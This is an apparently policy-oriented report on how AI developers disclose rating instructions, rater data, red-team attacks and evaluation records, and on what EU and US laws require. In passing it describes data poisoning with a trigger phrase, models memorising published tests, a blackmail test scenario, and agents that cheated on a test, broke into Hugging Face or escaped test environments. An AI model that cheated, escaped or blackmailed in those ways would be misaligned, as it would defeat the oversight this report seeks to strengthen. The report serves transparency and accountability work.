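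Most developers can use tiered disclosure, in which they publish part of a record and give vetted researchers, auditors and regulators different amounts of the rest. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) does this on a small scale. Anyone can download the competition documents it analyses and one set of reference labels, but researchers must send the corresponding author a "reasonable request" for the individual workers' labels and survey answers. Because access then depends on one person's judgment and availability, a developer that copies this arrangement should state who qualifies and how soon they will get an answer.

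### What outsiders can do with the records

Feffer and colleagues call a success rate "uninterpretable" without the instructions given to the red-teamers. If red-teamers find few harms, the model may be well defended, or the instructions may have left out its weak spot. Among the exercises they reviewed, some teams published their full prompts, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

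Outsiders can also find mistakes that the developer wasn't looking for. Because Movva and colleagues could read LMArena's votes alongside the answers, they discovered that voters favoured unsafe answers. The reruns of Anthropic's blackmail scenario used its published code.

A third reason to publish is that instructions contain choices about values, which people can't dispute if they haven't seen them. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) discusses a competition with a $500,000 prize pool in which OpenAI asked the public to find "novel" faults in two of its models. She points out that outsiders couldn't tell which faults OpenAI already knew about, or whether it had fixed them. She also asks who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention.

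*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists what companies should disclose to the public, auditors or both when they use RLHF for high-stakes systems.

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | The pretraining process and data; how the company selected and trained raters; how it chose examples for them; the type of feedback; checks on quality and consistency |
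| Reward model | The penalty used in training; how the company treated disagreement; test results, including red-teaming |
| Trained model | Test results, including red-teaming and tests for risky abilities such as deception |
| Wider safety measures | Internal and external audits; expected failures; plans to monitor and correct them |

If the examples come from a public app, the list also includes how the company guards against poisoning. For instance, a malicious user or rater could reward harmful answers to prompts that contain a certain phrase, training the model to misbehave whenever that phrase appears.

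A company could disclose everything on the list and still leave readers unable to interpret its results. The list includes how the company trained its raters but not the text of their instructions, although Casper and colleagues elsewhere call the choice of instructions a "second layer of arbitrary choice". It also omits the number of red-team attempts.

### Eight records and the harm each could do

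| Record | What a reader learns | Whom release could harm | Fullest form that avoids the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating instructions | What raters had to reward, and whose standard they applied | The developer, if rivals copy them | Full text of every version, with dates; remove only dangerous detail and methods for catching cheats |
| Facts about the rater pool | Whom the developer asked, and whom it left out | Raters with an unusual combination of traits | Recruitment, screening and pay in full; traits as separate totals, with small groups merged |
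| Individual ratings | Who disagreed, how consistently, and one rater's effect | Raters, if someone identifies them | Choices under random codes, without comments; traits only for vetted researchers |
| Users' conversations | What people really ask | Users and anyone they mention | Counts by topic, plus conversations that users knowingly donated |
| Red-team instructions | Which harms the exercise could find | The public, if they contain a working method | Full text without the method, plus a description of what is missing |
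| Attack prompts | How the attacks worked | The public, while they still work | Failed and harmless attacks in full; dangerous ones for vetted researchers and the affected developers |
| Full transcripts | Which steps a person supplied | Testers, people named, and the public if a reply gives dangerous help | Complete text with testers' consent; mark every cut and give its reason |
| Counts of attempts | How rare the behaviour was | Hardly anyone, beyond the developer's reputation | All of them, including failures and abandoned prompts |

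Counts also help address one of the worries that Ganguli and colleagues had before they released Anthropic's red-team data in 2022. They thought people might pick out nasty examples and publicise them as proof that AI models produce bad output. A reader who has all 38,961 attacks can check whether a quoted reply was typical. If the developer releases nothing, readers have no way to check this for a leaked reply.

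### Rating instructions and the precedent from Google

Google pays people to rate search results, and since 2015 it has published the full guidelines they follow. It says the ratings help it judge changes to its ranking software and don't directly move a page up or down. Website owners study the guidelines anyway, and consultants sell advice on how to display the experience, expertise, authority and trustworthiness that Google asks raters to look for.

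It's hard to tell whether publishing the guidelines made search results better or worse. Google released them to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group of website owners who couldn't read them. Some owners may have hired real experts, while others may only have added an impressive biography. Google has kept publishing new versions for more than a decade, which suggests that it finds the drawbacks tolerable, but this is weak evidence about the benefits.

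The worry about gaming the rules applies less to language models. Publishing rating instructions gives website owners new information they can use to raise their search rank, but a model's developer already has the instructions and trains the model to satisfy them. If the instructions reward a confident tone over a correct drug dose, the model will learn to favor tone whether or not the instructions are public, and publishing them lets a pharmacist object.

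### Why a behaviour document is not a rating guide

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave. Readers can use them to check a model's answers against the company's stated aims, but the documents don't show what a rater saw on a particular day.

One reason is that the same general principle can lead to opposite ratings. Suppose the health assistant's developer publishes the aim "be helpful and avoid harm". The rating guide could favor either answers that give clear dose limits or answers that advise seeing a doctor. Either rule would fit the aim, but switching from one to the other would reverse many votes on the ibuprofen answers.

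Rating guides also change more often than public documents and can be far more specific, as with Project Lily's rule against claims of personal experience. Raters may get further advice elsewhere, as the InstructGPT contractors did in their chat room. A reader who sees only the general aims would miss all of this.

Sometimes the public document is the instruction the rater received, as with the 16 principles that Bai and colleagues published for a model acting as rater. But the human raters in the same project worked under separate instructions.

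A developer could close most of this gap by publishing each rating guide with its dates and noting beside each rule which public principle it is meant to carry out. Readers could then spot rules with no matching principle and principles that no rule covers. The developer would still need to say how much the ratings counted in training, since rewards can also come from software checks, other models or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

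### Individual ratings

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail at which researchers release ratings. The hundred votes on the ibuprofen answers show what each level adds.

| Level | Invented entry | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| One combined label | A preferred | The majority's choice |
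| The split | 60 chose A, 40 chose B | How divided the raters were |
| Each rater's choices, under a code | Rater 17 chose B here and on 45 of 50 other medical questions | Whether the same people keep disagreeing |
| Choices with background | Rater 17 is a nurse, as are 30 of the 40 who chose B | Whether a group disagrees, and which |

One study compared individual raters with the majority label on eight tasks from three datasets. When judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a Cohen's kappa below 0.3 with the majority. When judging whether sentiment was positive or negative, more than 450 of 1,481 did. Some of these raters may have been careless, but no one can check this from a dataset that has only majority labels.

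The sentiment data included the raters' backgrounds. White raters' average kappa with the majority was 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black raters. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (the standard deviations were about 0.26). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. In this test, majority voting represented Black raters slightly less well than White raters. The comparison was possible only because the dataset retained the fourth level of detail.

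Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to release each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, and to include raters' social backgrounds where they can do so responsibly. They also ask developers to describe how they recruited and selected raters and assigned their work.

Removing names won't always make a rater anonymous. Suppose a developer has 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and publishes each one's gender, age band and country. Two genders, five age bands and four countries give 40 combinations. If raters fall into them at random, the chance that a given rater shares a combination with nobody else is

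$$\left(1-\frac{1}{40}\right)^{39} \approx 0.37$$

About 15 of the 40 would therefore be unique. If only one of them was a Kenyan man in his fifties, a colleague who knew he had worked on the project could look up every judgment he made about religion or abortion.

Anthropic's 2022 exercise avoided this by not linking attacks to the attackers' demographic details. Ganguli and colleagues published each attack with an arbitrary number for the person who made it, and released the results of a demographic survey only as totals. Of the 115 people surveyed, one was non-binary and one was Hispanic, so linking the answers to the attacks would have exposed them. But without that link, the researchers themselves couldn't test whether people from different backgrounds attacked differently. A developer that wants to test this could keep the link in a secure system, let vetted researchers run their analysis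 there, and release only results about groups large enough to hide individuals.

### Users' conversations

Consent is easier to get from red-teamers than from users. Anthropic told its red-team workers in advance that it might publish their conversations without names, and warned them not to include personal details. Users whose chats entered Project Lily's rating queue received no comparable warning about publication.

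Software can delete names and phone numbers, but the remaining text may still identify someone. If a user writes that she is the only midwife on a small island and has been taking codeine since her divorce, her neighbours would know who she is. Rewriting her message would protect her, but the model's answer depends on the prompt, so readers could no longer trust that the published prompt produced the published answer.

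Filters also miss some personal details. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information from the model. They wrote a filter for addresses, identity numbers and similar details, reviewed a sample by hand and removed every conversation the filter flagged, even though the model had invented some of the addresses. They warn that some personal details may remain. If a filter catches 95% of 1,000 conversations that contain such details, 50 are still published, and the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

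The safer way to report on real users' conversations is to publish the number on each topic and invite users to donate examples, showing them beforehand exactly what will appear. Donated conversations won't be typical, since people are unlikely to donate their most embarrassing ones, but the topic counts help readers judge what is missing.

### Two decisions about attack data

Anthropic released nearly all of its 2022 red-team attacks. Ganguli and colleagues argued that other researchers could use them to build safety classifiers, study what makes attacks work and develop automated methods. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and the whole project at least ten times as much, so few others could afford to repeat it.

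But the team also listed several dangers besides bad publicity. Someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model, readers could find the data distressing, and attackers could learn about weaknesses in deployed systems. The first danger was plausible, because in June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a model on posts from a notoriously racist message board and put it online.

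The team consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, and decided that the benefits were greater. It still felt it had decided "in a vacuum", and called for a neutral forum where developers could agree on rules for releasing such findings.

In 2026, Feffer and colleagues instead published the five original sets of instructions and the 45 versions they made from them, but not the full collection of attacks and replies. Researchers and the safety teams of affected developers can ask for the collection, and Feffer's team promised to notify the developers of the five openly available models first. Some replies contained usable instructions for harm, including a story that explained how to make the poison ricin. The paper prints enough of the story to show that it contained this detail, but stops before the working steps.

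They point out that their attack method and the original instructions were already public. In their view, an attacker would gain more from the paper's overall finding about instructions than from any single attack. When deciding whether to publish a file, it is better to ask how much it would add to an attacker's abilities than whether it looks offensive. A polite paragraph about a toxin may help a criminal more than a thousand insults would.

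Both decisions are defensible because the models differed. Publishing a weak model's wrong or vague answers does less damage than publishing a strong model's accurate ones. A developer should therefore decide separately for each exercise instead of relying on what Anthropic did in 2022.

Developers can also delay publication. OpenAI's policy for software vulnerabilities asks people who report one to keep the details private while the company works on a fix, and the company treats the report as confidential too. The same arrangement suits an attack on a hosted assistant if the developer sets a deadline. Without one, the developer could avoid publication by never finishing the fix. The arrangement works badly for models whose weights anyone can download because, as Weedon notes, their developer can't withdraw access or enforce new safeguards. Copies already downloaded will stay vulnerable,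 so the details of a dangerous attack may have to stay restricted for much longer.

Casper and colleagues add that developers can often describe a safety measure without giving enough detail to misuse it, and can show the rest privately to auditors. Feffer and colleagues suggest that when instructions are too dangerous to print, the developer can describe them along the thirteen dimensions, which include length, subject, examples and definitions of harm. Readers could then at least tell whether two exercises are comparable.

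### Trade secrets

A competitor could copy a rating guide that a company spent years improving, so the company has a fair claim to protect some of its work. That claim is stronger for some records than for others. Hundreds of contractors have read Project Lily's guides, and journalists have quoted them, so little in them is still secret. Users could also infer a rule against emojis from the product's responses. The exact mixture of training data or the settings of a reward model would be more valuable to a rival and harder to guess.

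CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the companies' dealings with evaluators, who said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. For example, the health assistant's developer might reward short answers because they cost less to produce. The developer may want to keep that business decision secret, but it could also explain why warnings disappear.

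A developer can deal with many of these cases by publishing a guide only after replacing it, or by blacking out a passage and giving the reason. It should also state roughly how much text it removed, so that readers don't mistake the rest for the complete guide.

### Models trained to pass published tests

Once a developer publishes its attack prompts, anyone, including the developer, can train a model on them, either deliberately or by collecting text from the web. The model may then refuse the published prompts without being any safer. It may also recognise a famous test, as recent Claude models may have done with the blackmail scenario.

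The usual remedy is to publish some prompts and keep the rest. Suppose the health assistant's developer has 1,000 attacks, publishes 500 chosen at random and keeps 500 secret. A new version gives harmful replies to 3% of the published attacks and 12% of the secret ones. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{500} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500}} \approx 0.016$$

The nine-point gap is more than five times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. The model has probably learned the published prompts. Readers should then rely on the 12%.

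The developer must choose at random which attacks to publish. If it published the easy ones and kept the hard ones secret, results on the two halves would differ even without any training on the test. The secret half also becomes less useful over time, because the developer learns something about its contents with each fix made in response to it. This objection therefore justifies withholding part of a test for a time, but not withholding the instructions, the method or the counts.

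### Access without publication

Someone outside the company can check the material it withholds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated and published their findings in August.

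The investigators had access to far more than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, and later invitations brought the total to six. The team "had to heavily delegate" its analysis to AI agents, which it said had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

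A random sample can help when there is too much to read. If 2% of a developer's ratings came from raters following an unpublished guide, an auditor who checks 150 ratings drawn at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them ($1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$). The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list, because a developer that chooses the sample can leave those ratings out. Sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones, and could easily miss a single decisive message between agents.

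In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share their evidence and conclusions.

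OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four evaluators' tasks. Two of the evaluators have published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table combines these accounts with those of CNA and Mother Jones.

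| Evaluator | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessment by six staff, with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
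| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, testing whether models undermine their own controls | OpenAI chooses which employees they can interview, and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
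| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Critics argue that OpenAI's version falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms don't match the promise.

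None of the OpenAI assignments that ITPro describes involves finding out what human raters had to do. OpenAI says evaluators can receive training data and technical documentation where their work requires it, and these might include rating guides. But researchers have clarified such guides in chat messages, among other places, so the lack of access to Slack could leave a gap here too. At Anthropic, the ban on customer data protects users' privacy, but it may also prevent anyone outside the company from checking how raters judged real conversations.

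Independence is a separate problem from access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named evaluator, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company. The METR arrangement, under which Anthropic can't veto findings about risks and METR can publicly dispute a redaction, deserves more weight.

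Earlier METR reviews offer a model for reporting on material that readers can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an Anthropic risk report. The reviewers used a version containing five passages that the public one omits, along with answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. After METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that the cuts hadn't affected the conclusions. Readers have to take his word for that, but they know what was removed. Apollo Research has secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

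A developer can also prove later that it hasn't changed its withheld files. It runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short code, and publishes the code with the report. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a different code, so an auditor or court that later sees the file can recompute the code and compare it with the published one. If a file is short, the developer should add random characters before computing the code, because otherwise someone could guess the contents and test each guess. A matching code proves only that the file hasn't changed, not that it was complete.

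### A disclosure record for one exercise

The record below is for an invented test of the health assistant. "Researchers" means people an outside panel has approved, and "auditor" means a firm with access to all the files. Regulators could ask for anything the auditor can see.

| Item | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the assistant approve more than the daily maximum of ibuprofen or paracetamol? | Public |
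| System tested | Version 3.1 with the app's normal system prompt, 5–16 October 2026; settings attached | Public |
| Red-teamers | 8 pharmacists and nurses, 16 members of the public; paid by the hour | Public, as totals |
| Red-team instructions | 410 words, with a definition of harm and two examples; one sentence removed because it gives a method that still works | Public; full text for researchers |
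| Attempts | 1,200 conversations, 50 per person; a further 40 from a pilot, not counted in the results | Public |
| Judging | Two pharmacists judged every conversation and agreed on 97% (kappa 0.73); a third settled the rest | Public, with the marking guide |
| Result | Approved an overdose in 72 of 1,200 conversations (6%): 51 of 300 in which the user claimed a doctor's permission, and 21 of the other 900 | Public |
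| Ordinary questions | Refused 48 of 600 harmless questions about the same drugs (8%) | Public, with half the questions |
| Use in training | 600 of the 1,200 conversations, chosen at random; the other 600 kept as a test | Public |
| Ratings | Nine pharmacists compared two replies to each training conversation, with three votes per pair; they split two to one on 150 of 600 pairs | Split for each pair public; each rater's choices, under codes, for researchers |
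| Rating instructions | Version 3, which tells raters to prefer clear dose limits to a bare refusal; version 2 attached for comparison | Public |
| After training | Overdose approvals on the 600 test conversations fell from 34 to 9; refusals of ordinary questions rose from 48 to 66 | Public |
| Example transcripts | Three successful and three failed attacks, drawn at random from the training half; dose figures cut and marked | Public, with the testers' consent |
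| Training conversations | All 600 in full | Researchers; public after 90 days, except attacks that still work |
| Test conversations | All 600 in full | Auditor, until the developer retires the test |
| Users' conversations | None used | Public |
| Outside check | The auditor drew 150 conversations at random, found all of them in the log and disputed two verdicts | Public |
| Withheld files | List of files, reason for withholding each, and a hash code for each | Public |
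| Known gaps | English only; two drugs; no conversations longer than six turns; the developer paid the auditor | Public |

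## What laws require and developers disclose

The disclosure record for the ibuprofen test contains far more than any of the rules below would require the developer to publish. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to address copyright, catastrophes, political bias or privacy, so the rules cover only part of the work of raters and red-teamers. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Relevant information | Who receives it | Start | Largest penalty |
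|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | How the developer trained the model and labelled data; red-teaming, for the most advanced models | EU and national authorities, on request | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, training summary | A general description of human-labelled data | Public | As above, but August 2027 for older models | As above |
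| California's AB 2013 | A summary of training datasets, including types of label | Public | January 2026 | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of tests for catastrophic risks | Public | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Public | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal purchasing rules | A training summary; for some uses, system prompts and details of later training | The agency buying the model | Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies | Loss of the contract, and some costs |
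| EU data protection law | Who receives personal data, and why | Users | May 2018 | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish its rating instructions, individual ratings or red-team instructions.

### What EU authorities can ask to see

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It requires a model's provider, usually its developer, to document how it trained and tested the model. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation but must keep trade secrets confidential.

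The article doesn't mention raters. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance, comes closer. In the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the Code, providers describe the main stages of training. The sample answer includes training a model "on a dataset of human preferences". Providers also describe how they obtained and selected their data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data".

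The recommended length for the second box is 300 words, which must also cover data selection and machine-written data. The red-team instructions for the invented ibuprofen test were longer than that. The health assistant's developer could write that 40 contractors compared answers for helpfulness and safety without telling the authorities that its guide favoured bare refusals. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute welcomes the question about annotation but wants providers to say more about the labour involved.

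The Commission can also demand any information beyond the form that it needs to check compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That could probably include a rating guide, if the Commission needed one to check a provider's description of its training.

Companies that build on someone else's model receive less information. If the health assistant's developer buys access to a model from a larger company, the European Commission's *Annex XII* entitles the developer to information about the type and origin of the training data and how the larger company curated it. But the form reserves the description of annotation methods for authorities. The developer may therefore have no right to know that the larger company told its raters to prefer refusals, even though the developer's own users will receive those refusals.

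The Act requires more from providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is in this category. These providers must carry out adversarial testing and describe it in detail in their technical documentation. Under the Code's safety chapter, they also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

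A random sample prevents the provider from choosing flattering examples, but five is very few. If the health assistant approved an overdose in 6% of test conversations, there would be a 73% chance that none of the five showed it ($0.94^5 \approx 0.73$). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

Providers of free, open-source models must publish the training summary, but they don't have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

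### What the EU training summary tells the public

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, including the later ones that use ratings. It treats people's contributions differently depending on how they reach the model:

- For data from human raters, the provider confirms that it used such sources and describes them in its own words. The template mentions "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" as an example.
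- For feedback from a model acting as rater, it identifies the model. It doesn't have to publish the principles the model followed.
- For users' conversations, it states whether it trained on them and describes the services they came from.

Red-team prompts count as training data only if the provider trains on them, not if it uses them only for testing. A system prompt that the model receives during use but isn't trained on doesn't count either.

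A short description may be enough. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, mentions preference data briefly, without giving the number of ratings or what raters had to reward. The template also doesn't require the proportions of different sources.

The Commission limited the required detail to protect trade secrets, and designed the summary largely for people with legal rights to enforce, such as authors whose books a developer has used. A rating guide would rarely help them. But the notice also says that the summary should help academics evaluate a model's limitations, and a few sentences about the raters' instructions would help them do that more than another list of websites. Providers can voluntarily add these sentences in the template's comment boxes.

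### EU enforcement since August 2026

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. *Article 101* now allows it to fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and let it respond.

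The European Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. A separate Commission regulation sets out the procedure for these evaluations and for choosing independent experts to help. Testing the model directly might reveal a tendency that the provider's documents don't mention, but it wouldn't show which ratings caused it.

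The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the Office. Many models therefore still lacked a training summary, the most basic public document, a year after the duty to publish one began.

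On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked a full picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

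She also said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to use the remaining powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and it calls for more capacity to check those claims.

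None of the reported questions is about what raters or red-teamers had to do. The question about outside testing comes closest, since a provider would find it hard to explain a test well without describing the testers' task. For now, the Commission is mostly checking that documents exist and that companies report serious incidents.

### State laws in the US

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning and testing, so the requirement covers preference comparisons. For labelled data, the summary must give the types of label. The health assistant's developer could probably comply by writing "preference labels", without explaining what the labels meant or how it had told raters to choose them.

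AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so anyone enforcing it would have to rely on another law, such as California's general ban on unfair business practices. This gives developers little incentive to disclose more than the minimum.

SB 53 is stricter but covers a different subject, catastrophic risk. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how they assessed these risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons or a model that evades control.

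The summary would therefore include a red-team exercise about biological weapons but not one about ibuprofen overdoses. Even for biological weapons, the law requires only a summary of the assessment and its results, not the instructions or transcripts. A company could report that expert testers found no serious risk without disclosing how many attempts they made.

SB 53 handles secrecy well. A developer can remove trade secrets or details that would endanger public safety, but it must describe the nature of each removal, justify it as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These rules closely resemble the practice of marking every removal in published red-team instructions.

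New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53, but companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. It won't require companies to publish rating guides.

### Selling a model to the US government

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which orders federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office (OMB) applies the order in its 2025 memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04).

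Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. Rating instructions are an obvious way to encode such judgments. If raters had to prefer answers that favoured one party's tax policy, the model would probably learn to favour it too. One might therefore expect agencies to ask for the rating guide first.

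The memo doesn't require them to do so. Agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report biased answers, and a model, system or data card. The card must summarise the training process, the risks and the test results, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

An agency may request more, depending on how it plans to use the model. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that this can include system prompts and steps taken during or after pretraining that affect the accuracy of answers. Lawfare also lists safety filters and bias evaluations. A guide telling raters how to treat disputed facts affects accuracy, so an agency could reasonably argue that it can request the guide too. A vendor could reply that the guide is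 commercially sensitive, since ExecutiveGov reports that agencies should avoid making companies reveal model weights and other sensitive technical data.

The Department of Energy (2026) applied the memo in an acquisition letter issued in May. The department's contracts must provide for independent tests such as prompt pairs. A tester sends two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the political party they mention, and compares the answers. This can reveal a slant without anyone reading the rating guide, but it can't show whether the slant came from raters, pretraining or the system prompt. For riskier uses, vendors must also disclose activities before and after training.

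The letter makes payment conditional on compliance and lets agencies terminate contracts for noncompliance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) adds that vendors can become liable for certain costs if an agency ends a contract for this reason. According to Crowell & Moring, termination is meant for vendors that refuse to correct a problem.

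The memo has large gaps. It exempts national security systems, and agencies must amend existing contracts only where practicable, which a critic in Lawfare calls a "free pass". The Energy Department's letter also leaves out its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories. The memo expires in December 2027.

Anything the vendor discloses goes to the agency, not the public. US freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets, so a journalist who asks the agency for a vendor's rating guide may receive nothing.

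### When a person reads a user's conversation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to tell people why it uses their personal data and who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient. The explanation has to be clear and easy to find. If contractors read users' questions about painkillers to rate the answers, users should be able to learn this before they ask.

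OpenAI's web page on human review at least gives a purpose. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether it does so clearly enough, and their answer may depend on what users see when they sign up. According to the Commission's template, the EU's training summary can't replace this notice.

Regulators have acted on human review before. In 2019, a contractor leaked recordings from Google's voice assistant to a Belgian broadcaster, revealing that people listened to some users' requests. Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings, and Google paused the reviews across the EU. As with Project Lily, many users learned of the reviews from a leak, though the law already required companies to inform them.

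The GDPR might give users access to some ratings. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that an examiner's comments on the exam answers of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, were Nowak's personal data. A rater's written summary of what a user seems to want is similar in some ways, since it records a judgment about an identifiable person's words. If the company can still link the summary to the user, she could argue that she has a right to a copy. The argument is weaker for a score that concerns only the model's reply. The company could also withhold parts that would harm other people's rights or reveal trade secrets.

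The US Energy Department's letter says contracts should prevent vendors from training their commercial products on government data without explicit permission. An official's conversation should therefore not end up in an ordinary rating queue for training. Consumers have to find the training setting and turn it off themselves.

### What developers volunteer

The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, measures how much companies disclose about their leading models, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Three indicators concern the people who produce training data. The first covers who supplied new human-made data, the second covers what instructions those people received, and the third covers where they worked, how much they earned and what protections they had.

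| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| xAI | 14 |

The 13 companies in the index scored 41 on average, down from 58 in the previous edition. The researchers changed the indicators and assessed a different group of companies, so the lower average doesn't show that every company became more secretive. DeepSeek's score shows that a company can release a model's weights without explaining how people shaped them.

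The total score is also a poor measure of openness about raters. A company could miss all three indicators on data work and still score 97. A reader who wants to know about rating instructions has to look up the indicator for them and then check what the company published, since a point for disclosure doesn't mean the instructions were good.

Anthropic is near the middle of the index. Its system card for Opus 5 lists kinds of work that raters and red-teamers did but doesn't include the instructions they received.

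The company's 2022 research papers disclosed more, as the table below shows. Those papers explained experimental methods to other researchers, while a system card mainly reports on a product's safety, which could explain the difference. So could competition, which has made training details more valuable. In either case, records for the older models can't substitute for records for current ones.

The next table separates what the law requires from what developers have volunteered and what became known through leaks.

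| Record | Law requires in public | Law requires in private | Volunteered | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the raters are | A general description of human-labelled data (EU) | Methods and resources for annotation (EU) | Anthropic's use of data companies | OpenAI's use of hundreds of contractors to read real chats |
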